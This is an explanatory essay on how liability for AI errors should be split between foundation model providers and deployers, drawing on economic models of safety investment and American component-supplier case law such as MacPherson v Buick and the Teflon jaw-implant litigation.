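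If the provider disclaims liability, the low-volume deployer will pay at most $90, so the provider must charge that to keep both kinds of customer. Halving the errors would let it charge $95, but the extra $5 would not cover the cost of $8 per customer, so it leaves the errors alone. If it promised to pay for every error, it could charge $100, but most of the compensation would go to the high-volume customers, who were already getting a bargain. After halving the errors and paying for the rest, it would keep $79.50 a customer instead of $90. These figures leave out the cost of serving customers, which is the same either way. The provider therefore disclaims liability, and the model stays less safe than it should be.

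The result changes if the high-volume deployer values access at only $105. This deployer would now be the first to leave, because without compensation or better safety it would pay at most $65. A provider that halves the errors can keep $77 per customer if it disclaims liability, $79.50 if it covers losses in full, and $82 if it covers two thirds of each loss. It therefore chooses to halve the errors and cover two thirds of each loss, even though no law requires it to.

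Hua and Spier show more generally that a seller accepts liability when the customers who have the most accidents gain the least from the product after subtracting their losses, and disclaims it when they gain the most. In the second case, a law requiring full compensation restores the right level of safety if all the customers still buy. If the higher price drives some away, the best compulsory payment is less than the full loss. It is about a fifth of the harm in one of their simulations and zero in another where safety costs slightly more.

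Hua and Spier add that their argument extends to sales between businesses, and parts of it carry over to models. Hospitals and banks probably have more to lose from an error than a firm that writes slogans, and may also gain more from a good model. If so, a provider would want to disclaim liability. Offering a range of models at different prices would not change this, because the seller in their analysis still disclaims liability on every version.

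But providers charge by the token, so high-volume customers already pay more, and providers have less need to separate customers by volume through contract terms. They may still struggle to separate customers whose tokens carry different risks. Another difference is that buyers in the model suffer the losses themselves, whereas a deployer loses money from a patient's injury only if the law makes it pay or its customers leave. A provider's promise to compensate the deployer is therefore worth little where the deployer owes nothing.

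A disclaimer alone does not show that a firm has market power. Hua and Spier cite Choi and Spier (2014), in which competing firms also promise too little compensation. Each firm tries to attract low-risk customers, who care least about compensation, and leave high-risk customers to its rivals.

### Does competition make products safer?

Sellers also take care to protect their reputations, and market power can strengthen this motive, because a seller that earns more from each customer loses more when one leaves. Suppose a provider could save $20 per clinic by skipping extra training, but doing so would create a 50 percent chance of losing two years of the clinic's business. If the provider earns $30 a year from the clinic, it expects to lose $30 by skipping the training, so it does the training. If competition has cut its earnings to $15 a year, it expects to lose only $15, so it skips the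 training.

Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, study this effect among a few rivals selling differentiated products. In their model, customers also have to take care, and they take less if they expect full compensation, so the best rule is often partial liability backed by reputation. When products become more alike, prices fall, reputation is worth less, and the best level of liability rises. Adding sellers has no such consistent effect. Chen and Hua explain that another rival reduces the value of a good reputation but also reduces what a firm can save by cutting corners, presumably because each firm serves fewer customers.

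If models are becoming interchangeable, the case for provider liability should get stronger as prices fall, because a provider in a price war has the weakest reason to protect its reputation. The opposite worry, that liability raises an already high price and so reduces output, is greatest for a provider whose customers cannot easily leave. Both arguments can be right about different providers.

Reputation, however, depends on customers finding out who was at fault. A clinic may never learn that the AI model, rather than the software company's instructions, caused a summary to omit an allergy. If it does, it may blame AI summaries in general. Baniak, Grajzl and Guse, in *Producer Liability and Competition Policy When Firms are Bound by a Common Industry Reputation*, find that when firms share a reputation, the care they take depends on the market's structure, even where it would not in the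 traditional economic model. They also find that a market with no producer liability can do better than one with strict liability, depending on the damages courts award.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) go further, arguing that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, since market forces and regulation already encourage safety. Their argument concerns injuries to a manufacturer's own customers. As Daughety and Reinganum note, Polinsky and Shavell would still make firms pay for harm to third parties, such as the patient in the clinic case.

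### Providers as gatekeepers

Online marketplaces such as Amazon offer another comparison, because they stand between many sellers and the people those sellers may hurt. A platform can charge sellers more or remove some of them, and a provider that serves its model through an API can do the same to deployers.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform that hosts safe and harmful firms without knowing which is which. To apply this to AI, suppose a careful deployer earns $50 from using a model and causes $10 of expected harm, while a careless one earns $60 and causes $80. One deployer in five is careless. Society would be better off without the careless deployers, since they cause more harm than they earn.

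If deployers can pay for all the harm they cause, the careless ones leave the market on their own, and there is no need to make the provider liable. Suppose instead that deployers can pay only a fifth of it, like the software company with $20,000 facing a claim for $100,000. A careful deployer expects to pay $2 in damages and will pay the provider up to $48. A careless one expects to pay $16 in damages and will pay the provider up to $44. A provider with no liability prefers to charge $44 and serve everybody, because charging $48 would lose a fifth of its customers for a gain of $4 on each of the rest. If the provider has to pay the remaining four fifths of the harm, it makes about $25 per potential customer at $44 and $32 at $48, so it raises the price and the careless deployers leave.

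The price can screen out careless deployers only if they have something to lose. If deployers have no assets, the careless ones will pay up to $60 and the careful ones only $50, so no price removes the careless ones alone. The provider then has to find and block them itself. Full liability gives it too much incentive to do this, because the provider ignores the customer's own earnings. It would lose $30 on each careless customer it kept, while society would lose only $20. By Hua and Spier's formula, the provider should pay 87.5 percent of the harm in this case. A provider that sometimes blocks careful deployers by mistake has less incentive to screen, which is a reason to make it pay more.

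Hua and Spier find that liability can improve screening even when two platforms compete, though the best level of liability may be lower than for a monopoly. If buyers can see how well a platform screens and bear all the harm themselves, the need to attract them gives the platform enough incentive to screen well, and liability can even make things worse. Patients can neither observe a provider's screening nor choose its model, so their position is closer to that of the bystanders in Hua and Spier's main analysis.

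Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, is less favourable to platform liability. In Zennyo's model, sellers invest less in safety if the platform shares liability, so a platform that is free to choose takes on none. Compulsory liability is more likely to help consumers if the platform has little market power or faces competition. It is less likely to help if the platform sells its own goods alongside its sellers' or if the sellers are judgment-proof. Foundation model providers often sell applications that compete with those of deployers, so the finding about platforms that sell their own goods applies to them.

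The two models seem to disagree about judgment-proof sellers, whose lack of money is Hua and Spier's main reason for platform liability. Much of the difference comes from what the platform can do about them. When Zennyo lets the platform invest in screening them out, liability encourages it to do so and the gains increase. A provider that asks deployers for proof of insurance and checks how they use its model fits this more favourable version. One that signs up anybody with a credit card does not, and one that releases its model for download can neither screen users nor charge them.

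Both models also leave out the possibility that an AI provider caused the error itself. A marketplace, by contrast, passes along goods that other firms made, and it can make them safer only by choosing its sellers well. If the fault lay in training that none of the provider's customers could see, it would be odd to excuse the provider because those customers were solvent and carefully screened.

### One model behind many products

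Daughety and Reinganum's result that market structure does not affect care depends on their assumption that the cost of care rises with the quantity sold. This assumption does not hold for a round of safety training, which serves every deployer at once. Geistfeld notes that when the cost of safety depends on output in a different way, a monopolist's output can affect how safe its product is.

Suppose a $5,000 fix would prevent $10 of expected harm at each of 1,000 deployers. A fully liable provider serving all of them would save $10,000, so it would make the fix. If four providers served 250 deployers each, each would save only $2,500, and none would make it. If all four did, they would spend $20,000 to prevent $10,000 of harm. Concentration can therefore improve safety, which is the best argument for putting liability on a large provider instead of on each of its customers. But this advantage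 depends on the number of deployers served, and a provider that uses its market power to raise prices will serve fewer. If it kept only 400 customers, the fix would save it $4,000, which is less than the fix costs, so it would not make it.

The same sharing can also bankrupt the provider. Suppose each of the 1,000 deployers has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that costs $100,000. If the accidents are unrelated, the provider can expect about one claim a year and almost never more than five. With $1 million in assets, it can pay these claims and would willingly spend $5,000 to remove the risk.

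Now suppose the accidents all come from one hidden flaw. In 999 years out of 1,000 nothing happens, and in the other year every deployer has an accident. The expected harm is still $100,000 a year, but the harm in the bad year is $100 million. The provider could easily pay for any one accident, but it is judgment-proof against this flaw because it can lose only its $1 million. The risk therefore costs it an average of $1,000 a year, and it will not spend $5,000 on the fix.

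Testing is needed to show how closely real failures coincide across products, and most cases probably fall between these extremes. Market power has mixed effects on the danger. A provider with high profits has more to lose and more money to pay claims, but if its position rests on supplying most of the market, a single flaw also reaches more people. The share of claims a provider can pay depends on its assets per deployer. Four providers with $1 million and 250 deployers each could pay 4 percent of the claims from a flaw in their own model, while a single provider with $1 million and 1,000 deployers could pay 1 percent. With $4 million, the single provider could also pay 4 percent.

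Shared flaws are also a reason to keep deployers liable. Each deployer faces only one of the thousand claims, and with $20,000 apiece they could pay $20 million in total, twenty times what the provider has. Patients would collect 21 percent of their losses instead of 1 percent. Each deployer would also have $20 a year at stake, so together they would pay up to $20,000 a year for a model without the flaw, far more than the $5,000 cost of fixing it. The provider could recover that cost through its price, but only if deployers could tell that it had fixed the flaw.

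## Economic models of safety investment in AI supply chains

The reasoning so far came from economic models of guns, taxis and online marketplaces. Since 2025, several researchers have published economic models built for AI, in which the provider improves a product and the deployer then improves it further. Because the provider goes first, it can anticipate how the deployer will respond when deciding how much to spend.

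### A safety floor that lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the effects of a regulator setting a minimum level of safety for the provider, the deployer or both. Once the minimum is set, the two firms agree how to split the revenue. The provider then raises the model's safety from zero to g. The deployer observes g, raises safety further to s and sells the product. If either firm declines to take part, both get nothing.

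The simplest version treats safety as the product's only attribute, and the payoffs are:

- Provider: δrs − c₀g²
- Deployer: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the provider's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. Costs rise with the square of the work done, so each extra unit costs more than the last. In this model, customers pay for safety and no one else is harmed.

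Suppose r is 2, the firms split revenue equally, and both cost parameters are 0.5. Each firm then earns 1 for every unit of final safety, so it adds safety until its marginal cost reaches 1. The provider therefore raises safety to 1, and the deployer raises it to 2. Each firm earns 2, spends 0.5 and keeps 1.5.

Now the regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach a safety level of 1.8. The product is already at 2, but the provider can now contribute nothing and leave the deployer to reach 1.8 alone. The provider then keeps 1.8 instead of 1.5. The deployer earns 1.8, spends 1.62 and keeps 0.18, which is still better than leaving the market. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.8. Without the requirement, the provider could not profit from contributing nothing, because the deployer would stop at 1 and the provider would earn only 1.

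Laufer and colleagues prove that a safety floor on deployers backfires exactly when it is below the safety level the firms would choose without regulation and the provider, by contributing the least that keeps the deployer in business, earns more than it did without the rule. For a floor θ, that minimum contribution is the larger of zero and θ − √((1 − δ)rθ/c₁). With a floor of 1.8, the second value is 1.8 − √3.6, or about −0.1, so the provider can contribute nothing. This floor backfires because it is below the unregulated level of 2 and the provider's payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.8. Every floor between 1.5 and 2 backfires in this example. A floor below 1.5 changes nothing, because the provider would earn less than 1.5 by relying on it.

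| Rule | Provider contributes | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider keeps | Deployer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Deployer floor of 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Deployer floor of 3 | 0.55 | 2.45 | 3 | 2.85 | 0 |
| Provider floor of 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| Provider floor of 2, deployer floor of 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A high floor on the deployer raises safety, but the provider takes the whole gain by contributing just enough to keep the deployer from quitting. Floors on both firms work best, and both firms prefer them to no rule. The firms could not reach this outcome through a simple promise. If the provider contributed 2 on the understanding that the deployer would also add 2, the deployer would do better to add only 1, and the provider would end up with 1. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation here as a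 commitment device and suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for it.

The provider's bargaining strength affects how much a weak safety floor can reduce safety. With these costs, the firms reach a safety level of 2 without regulation, however they split the revenue. If the provider takes a quarter of the revenue, floors between 1.75 and 2 lower safety. If it takes three quarters, floors between about 1.26 and 2 do, so a badly chosen floor could cut safety by more than a third. Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern in their own example and prove that, for any split in which both firms get a share, some weak floor lowers safety.

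They also simulated 49,686 games in which firms choose performance as well as safety. Backfiring appeared again when the deployer's floor was just below the unregulated level. The firms' combined payoff was highest when both faced a floor. In related simulations with a floor on the deployer alone, the provider spent only on performance and left safety to the deployer.

### When a negligence standard acts like a floor

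Laufer and colleagues model regulation with strict penalties. Negligence is different because a court orders damages only after someone gets hurt, but a deployer that owes damages only if it falls below a standard has a similar reason to meet the standard and not exceed it.

A court's standard acts like a safety floor if it measures the finished product, such as the share of summaries that omit an allergy. If the court instead looks at the deployer's own work, such as whether the software company built the allergy screen, the provider can't cut its own safety investment and rely on the deployer to make up the difference. Suppose the standard in the example requires the deployer to add 1.2 units of safety to whatever model it receives. The provider still earns 1 for each unit it contributes, so it contributes 1, and final safety rises to 2.2.

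A standard for the finished product can backfire even if courts rarely enforce it. If a deployer expects to pay 0.32 or more in damages for missing the 1.8 standard, it will comply even when the provider contributes nothing. If it expects to pay only 0.1, the provider has to contribute about 0.35 to make compliance worthwhile, but final safety is still 1.8.

This is a problem for the rule that makes the provider strictly liable unless the deployer was negligent. That rule induces both firms to take care when each can be judged on its own precautions. Under a standard for the finished product, the provider pays for the harm that remains, so it gains a little from greater safety. If each unit of final safety saves it 0.2 in damages, it still does better by contributing nothing, and safety still falls to 1.8. It invests again only when the saving exceeds 0.6 per unit, compared with the 1 it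 earns in revenue.

Strict liability for deployers has no threshold for the provider to exploit. If each unit of safety saves the deployer 0.2 in damages, the deployer adds 1.2 units and the provider still contributes 1, so total safety reaches 2.2. This assumes that the deployer can pay damages and that the business remains worth running.

### Competing deployers and bargained fees

The backfiring effect disappears in the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), where one provider serves several competing deployers. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each deployer separately over the access fee. Each deployer then decides how much further training to do, and finally the deployers all choose how much to produce. Only the deployers bear the cost of accidents at first, through lost reputation or penalties.

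Tsoy measures safety work in units of training data. If the provider collects n units and a deployer collects k, the deployer's model effectively has k + n^ρ units. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for any particular task. A deployer's cost per unit of output is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where a is the part that more safety data cannot reduce, b sets the size of the part that it can reduce, and β sets how fast that part shrinks as data is added.

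Each deployer has a target amount of data, K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is its cost per unit of data and A is the profit it loses when its unit cost rises. It collects the data the provider has not supplied, k = K − n^ρ, or none if the provider has already supplied more than K.

The provider's formula depends on whether deployers are still adding data of their own. With a flat subscription fee, and with m deployers, the provider collects:

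- n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)) while deployers are still investing
- n = (mφρβbA/λₚ)^(1/(1+ρβ)) once they have stopped

It chooses the smaller of the two, where λₚ is its own cost per unit and φ is its bargaining power, the fraction of each deployer's gain that it captures in the fee.

For example, suppose there are eight deployers, each aiming for an effective total of 5, that φ and ρ are both one half, and that each unit of data costs 1. The provider collects 4 units, which are worth 2 to each deployer, and every deployer adds 3. If the provider collected 16 units instead, they would be worth 4 to each deployer. The extra data would cost the provider 12 and save the deployers 16 in total. But the provider would recover only half of that saving in higher fees, so it stops at 4. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, because the deployers would be willing to pay jointly for more upstream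 training but negotiate separately.

In this example, a stronger provider invests more, collecting 9 units of data instead of 4 if φ rises from one half to three quarters. This makes safety cheaper but does not raise it, because final safety stays at the deployers' target of 5 until the provider alone supplies more than that. Adding deployers also leads the provider to invest more, because each unit of its data then serves more customers. But more rivals cut each deployer's profit and lower its target, so final safety falls as deployers are added until the provider alone supplies more than the target, and rises after that.

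Charging by the token, as most providers do, weakens the provider's incentive. If the eight deployers' products are moderately similar (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the upstream data is worth about 1.65 to each deployer under token fees, compared with 2 under a subscription.

Deployers, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer that reduces its accident costs can produce more cheaply and take sales from its rivals, and it doesn't count their losses. With eight moderately similar deployers, each one values a cost reduction at 3.3 times what it is worth to the industry. Their safety investment is then about right for "market welfare", which also includes the benefit to buyers. But market welfare leaves out any harm to consumers that fines don't cover, so investment that is excessive for industry profit may still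 be too little for the people at risk. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, warn that price competition can instead give deployers less reason to improve a model.

### Why the floor no longer backfires

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard, whether on deployers or on the provider, never reduces the provider's investment or final safety. For example, if deployers aim for a safety level of 5, a standard of 4 changes nothing. A standard of 6 makes each deployer add 4 units instead of 3, while the provider's investment stays the same. A standard that is too strict can still drive firms away from the technology.

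Tsoy attributes the difference to the stylised quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' earlier model, which also does not model competition and bargaining directly. Two differences between the models seem to matter most. In Tsoy's model, the deployer has a safety target and makes up any shortfall left by the provider, whereas in the earlier model it adds a fixed amount to whatever the provider supplies. The firms in the earlier model also agree on a share before the provider invests, so the provider can neglect safety and still collect its share. In Tsoy's model they bargain afterwards, and a provider that has neglected safety gets a lower fee.

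Changing only the fee in the earlier example prevents the backfiring. Suppose that after the provider invests, it receives a lump sum equal to half of the deployer's revenue net of the deployer's safety costs. With no floor, the provider contributes 1 and the deployer adds 2, because it now keeps all the revenue from extra safety, for a total of 3. Under a floor of 2.5, a provider that contributed nothing would save 0.5 in costs, but its fee would fall from 2 to about 0.94, so it keeps investing.

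Real contracts probably include both patterns. A large customer that tests a finished model and then negotiates a discount resembles Tsoy's deployers. The maker of the note summariser takes a posted price and can't easily switch providers, so its provider may lose little by leaving the maker more work. The risk of backfiring is therefore probably greatest for small deployers that depend on one provider.

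### Making the provider liable when fees can adjust

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the provider liable too and lets the two firms bargain over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee. If the law merely moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the provider, the fee rises but investment and profits stay the same. This matches the earlier result that the division of liability between solvent firms makes no difference if they can contract over each other's care.

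If the law adds new liability instead, safety investment can rise or fall. It increases with (1 − a − w) × b, where a is the unavoidable part of the liability cost, b is the avoidable part, and w is the provider's cost of running the model. Suppose 1 − a − w is 0.5 and b is 0.02, so the product is 0.010. If a new liability adds 0.1 to a and 0.01 to b, the product becomes 0.4 × 0.03, or 0.012, and investment rises. If it adds 0.2 to a instead, the product is 0.009 and investment falls, because the business is less profitable and smaller. Provider liability thus works better for errors that training can remove.

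Tsoy argues that competition from rival providers or open-weight models would lower fees by giving deployers a better alternative, but would not change investment in the main model. However, a deployer that actually switched to an open model would lose the benefit of the provider's safety work. Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors and excludes catastrophes.

### When the user cannot see the provider's effort

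Both models assume that deployers can see how much the provider has invested, whereas *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) assumes that they can't. A single developer sells an AI system to an expert, such as a doctor, who must choose between a safe option and a risky one that may injure a third party. The system recommends one of the two. With some probability its recommendation rests on sound information; otherwise it is equally likely to be either option, but is stated just as confidently. The expert can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes a hallucination some of the time.

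If the expert is liable for the harm, the developer invests nothing in accuracy because, like Shavell's restaurants, it cannot charge for improvements customers cannot see. This is true even if the developer is a monopolist, although a monopolist does provide proper safety when buyers know the risk.

If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy until one more unit costs qH/2, where q is the probability that the risky option is harmful and H is the size of the harm. The factor of one half arises because a coin flip recommends the risky option half the time. But the expert then has less reason to check, since the developer will pay the damages. If the expert does check and catches a fraction m of hallucinations, the developer's incentive shrinks to (1 − m)qH/2.

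De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability can do better only if it induces the user to check and the checking is worth its cost. In one of their numerical examples, a doctor is considering an operation that is worth 4 to the doctor but has a 30 percent chance of doing harm worth 20 to the patient, plus a loss of 4 to the doctor's reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80 percent of hallucinations. In the table, soundness is how often the recommendation rests on good information.

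| Initial soundness | Liable party | Soundness after investment | Does the doctor check? | Joint profit per case | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Doctor | 50% | Yes | 1.12 | 1.5% |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 0.99 | 5.5% |
| 70% | Doctor | 70% | Yes | 1.74 | 0.9% |
| 70% | Developer | 80% | No | 1.78 | 2.9% |

User liability is better when the system is mediocre, and developer liability is better once initial soundness passes about 65 percent. De Chiara and colleagues infer that the best rule may shift from user liability to developer liability as the technology improves.

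The last column is a reason for some caution about that advice. At 70 percent, developer liability gives the higher joint profit, but about three times as many patients are harmed. This is still an improvement in the model because damages compensate patients in full, and because a doctor who checks also turns down some operations that would have gone well. Anyone who thinks money does not fully make up for an injury should switch to developer liability later than the model implies, if at all.

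A doctor with a lot of reputation at stake may check the system's output more than is worthwhile, even when the developer would pay for errors. Such a doctor may instead avoid the system altogether, knowing they would have little incentive to check its output. Better checking can also lead the developer to invest too little in accuracy, because it expects the doctor to catch most errors.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a version of the rule that shifts the loss to a careless firm. Under this version, the developer pays if the doctor checked, and the doctor pays otherwise. This gives the doctor too strong a reason to check. If a court can verify that a check took place but not what it found, the doctor in the example keeps checking until soundness reaches about 95 percent, compared with 89 percent under plain user liability. Those checks are useless because the doctor goes ahead with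 the operation even after finding a hallucination. When the system is highly accurate, the doctor doesn't check at all, so the developer escapes liability and stops investing.

The case for developer liability depends on the developer's effort being hidden from users. If users could see the system's true accuracy, user liability would lead to the right amount of investment and checking. Published tests or outside audits would therefore strengthen the case for making users or deployers pay, provided that the tests measured accuracy on the task at hand. The model also assumes that both parties can pay damages in full and that the user is a doctor who sees each recommendation. The company that sells the summariser can test its product and design the review screen, but it can't read every summary, so the clinic would be better placed to do some of the checking.

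### What the record can prove

A liability rule that depends on whether someone checked requires evidence of the check. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) focuses on such evidence in a model where the AI acts as the doctor instead of assisting one. In the model, courts, insurers and regulators can base responsibility only on what the medical record shows, including the system's inputs, warnings, prescriptions and follow-up instructions.

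Suppose the AI tells a patient to return in two days if a fever persists, and the patient becomes seriously ill a week later. The AI may have missed the infection, the patient may have ignored the advice, or the illness may have worsened despite good care. If the record makes clear which of these happened, Chan shows that strong liability for the AI's errors gives the right incentives. If it doesn't, liability for the outcome also insures patients against the results of their own choices, and there may be no rule that achieves the ideal result. Depending on the record, the best rule could be strict liability, negligence, a safe harbour (protection for firms that follow set practices), shared fault or no liability.

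AI developers can also influence their future liability by choosing what their systems record, which Chan calls "algorithmic defensive design". For example, a company could fill the log with warnings that help it in court but don't help the patient. The summariser raises a similar problem, because a provider that keeps detailed logs of its model's behaviour may be the only one able to show which firm caused an error. A duty to keep and share logs could therefore make fault-based liability workable where it would otherwise fail.

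### Access before attackers arrive

Providers also decide when customers get a model, which affects how useful it is to hold those customers liable. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both use AI to search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one. If the bank gets the model first, it can remove flaws before any attack begins, and greater liability makes it work harder during that time.

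Partial liability can be better than full liability even when the bank has a head start. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its software quickly will hurry, and the bank may then spend more on additional defence than it saves in expected harm. As the head start lengthens, the best level of liability rises or stays the same, and if the bank begins with few flaws, a long enough head start makes full liability best. But delaying the model to provide a head start also deprives everyone else of the model's benefits, so a short head start with partial liability may be preferable.

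A provider can prevent harm through how it releases a model, which damages alone would not account for. Releasing a model to everyone at once makes it harder for the provider's business customers to protect themselves, which weakens the case for making those customers pay for the whole loss.

### How the models differ

| Model | Firms and market power | Third parties harmed? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
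| Laufer and colleagues | One provider and one or more deployers; the provider's power is its share of revenue | No; safety matters only through revenue | A weak floor on deployers alone can lower safety, and floors on both firms can help both |
| Tsoy | One provider and several competing deployers; they bargain over fees | Not in the main model; an appendix adds harm to consumers | Floors don't backfire, and splitting existing liability changes only the fee |
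| De Chiara and colleagues | One developer that sets its price, and one user | Yes, with full compensation | User liability wins only if it induces checking; otherwise developer liability does at least as well |
| Chan | An AI that acts as the doctor, and its patient; market power is not central | The patient is the person harmed | The best rule depends on what the medical record can prove |
| Gans | A bank and an attacker; access to the model can be staged | The harm comes from a breach at the bank | The best level of liability depends on the bank's head start |

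Market power has different effects in the first three models. Without regulation, a provider that takes a larger share of revenue does more safety work in both Laufer and colleagues' model and Tsoy's, because it keeps more of what the work earns. Under a weak minimum safety standard for deployers, a larger provider share worsens the outcome in Laufer and colleagues' model but does no harm in Tsoy's. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, the developer can capture the user's entire expected gain and still has no reason to improve accuracy unless it is liable.

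The results therefore support provider liability most clearly where customers cannot judge a model's safety, whatever the provider's market power. Where large deployers test models and bargain over fees, the division of liability matters less, and deployer liability would work about as well. Where a small deployer can do neither, a rule based only on the finished product may let the provider cut back on precautions. A court could avoid this by judging each firm on its own precautions, if it can find out what they were.

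## Court precedents on suppliers of components

American courts have divided responsibility between the makers of parts and the makers of finished products for more than a century. They usually determine where the defect came from before deciding what each company owes. Almost none of the older cases involve software, so a lawyer applying them to a foundation model has to argue that the model resembles a physical part, such as a car wheel or a sheet of plastic film.

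### The wheel on the Buick

Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick at eight miles an hour when a wheel collapsed and he was thrown out. The wheel's spokes were made of defective wood. Buick had bought the wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company and had not tested the wood. Imperial had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels without any earlier case of bad wood. MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. Courts at the time generally let only the direct buyer sue a careless manufacturer, except over products such as poisons.

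In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), the New York Court of Appeals ruled for MacPherson. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a maker owes a duty of care to people other than the buyer if its product is reasonably certain to endanger people when carelessly made and the maker knows that those others will use it without testing it again. Buying parts from a reputable supplier did not excuse Buick from inspecting them. Buick was responsible for the finished car, so it had to put the parts through "ordinary and simple tests", and it needed to take more caution the more probable the danger was.

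The software company that sells the note summariser is in Buick's position and can't defend itself by saying that it bought the model from a famous provider. An ordinary test might be to run a few hundred records with known allergies through the tool and count the summaries that leave the allergies out. This test would miss rare omissions, but Cardozo's rule covers only defects that a reasonable inspection would find.

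Cardozo left open whether Imperial Wheel, which supplied the wheel, could also be liable. Its carelessness could hurt a driver only if Buick failed to inspect the wheel, and he thought this might make the supplier's fault too remote. In an earlier case about a steam boiler, the manufacturer knew that the buyer would run its own test, and Cardozo accepted that this affects how much care a manufacturer owes to strangers. A foundation model provider could make the same argument about deployers that test its model before selling anything.

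### When the supplier is liable

Later courts did hold suppliers liable for defective parts. The standard statement of the modern rule is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1997. It binds nobody until a court adopts it. Under section 5, the seller of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

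- The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), finding that every court that had considered the issue had accepted the underlying doctrine. Davis, a worker at a microwave oven factory, reached into a metal press to remove a piece of scrap. The press had a light curtain, which stops the machine when something blocks its beam, but the factory's layout put a robot in the beam's path, so the curtain had to be off. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand. Komatsu had made the press, while another company had drawn up the layout to the factory's specifications.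 A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu because nothing was wrong with the press itself.

The reasons given for the rule are fairness and cost. A seller liable for every product that contained its part would need enough expertise to review the decisions of companies already responsible for those products. Under the official comments on section 5, a seller substantially participates if it designs a component to work specifically as part of one product, helps to change the product so that the component fits, or plays a substantial role in choosing the component. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough.

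A provider would probably have participated substantially if its engineers fine-tuned a model to summarise this one company's records, but would not have if it only answered support questions about its API. The table applies section 5 to three causes of the missing allergy, assuming a court treats the summariser and the model as products and finds the summariser defective.

| Why the summary omitted the allergy | Software company | Provider |
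|---|---|---|
| The model drops items from long records in every product built on it | Liable | Liable, if the fault counts as a defect in the model |
| The software company limited summaries to 150 words | Liable | Not liable |
| The provider's engineers helped design the tool around the 150-word limit | Liable | Liable |

The software company is liable in all three cases because the seller of a finished product is liable for defects in the parts it bought. The rule therefore determines only whether the patient can also sue a second firm. If she can, the court still has to divide the damages between the two firms.

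A component can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning, according to the California Supreme Court, which is quoted in the notes to the state's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*. A provider that knew its model lost items from long records and told nobody could therefore be liable even if the model was as good as any on the market.

### Teflon in the jaw

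The hardest cases for section 5 involve a sound material used in a defective product. Charles Homsy, a researcher at a Houston hospital, invented a spongy implant material in the late 1960s and founded Vitek to sell it. Vitek's jaw implant had a layer of Du Pont's Teflon film to protect the material underneath from wear. The film broke into particles, and patients suffered pain and bone damage. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the implants in 1983 and ordered them off the market in 1991. Du Pont had already stopped supplying Vitek because of the lawsuits. Vitek went bankrupt, and its patients sued Du Pont.

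In *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the patients in about 280 consolidated cases. The court reasoned that a supplier may be strictly liable for a part that fails because of its own flaw, but that when a buyer chooses a sound part it should not have used, the defect is in the design of the finished product. The Teflon film in the implants had many safe uses, and Vitek, the implant manufacturer, had decided to put it in a joint.

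The patients argued that Du Pont could have foreseen the use of its Teflon in implants. The judges held that foreseeability was irrelevant, because otherwise a supplier would need an expert in every customer's line of business. They also thought this burden was out of proportion to the sale, since an implant that cost at least $50 contained a few cents' worth of Teflon. They recognised exceptions for parts designed for a particular use and for suppliers that control the design of the final product.

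Du Pont foresaw the use, and in 1967 it wrote to Homsy's hospital that it did not make Teflon for medical purposes and that published studies showed pure Teflon wore badly in load-bearing joints. It required the hospital to sign a statement accepting responsibility. Homsy replied that he knew the studies and that later research had solved the problem.

Judge Heaney, dissenting, would have let a jury decide what Du Pont knew and whether it should have warned Vitek better or refused to sell. He wrote that there was evidence Du Pont knew Teflon could disintegrate in such a joint regardless of the implant's design. Holding it responsible for a danger it already knew about would not force suppliers to research every possible use of their products.

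Heaney's rule is attractive, but it gives suppliers a reason to avoid learning about dangers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to similarly discourage the companies that build the most advanced AI models from investigating and disclosing risks, so he wants regulation before release as well as liability afterwards.

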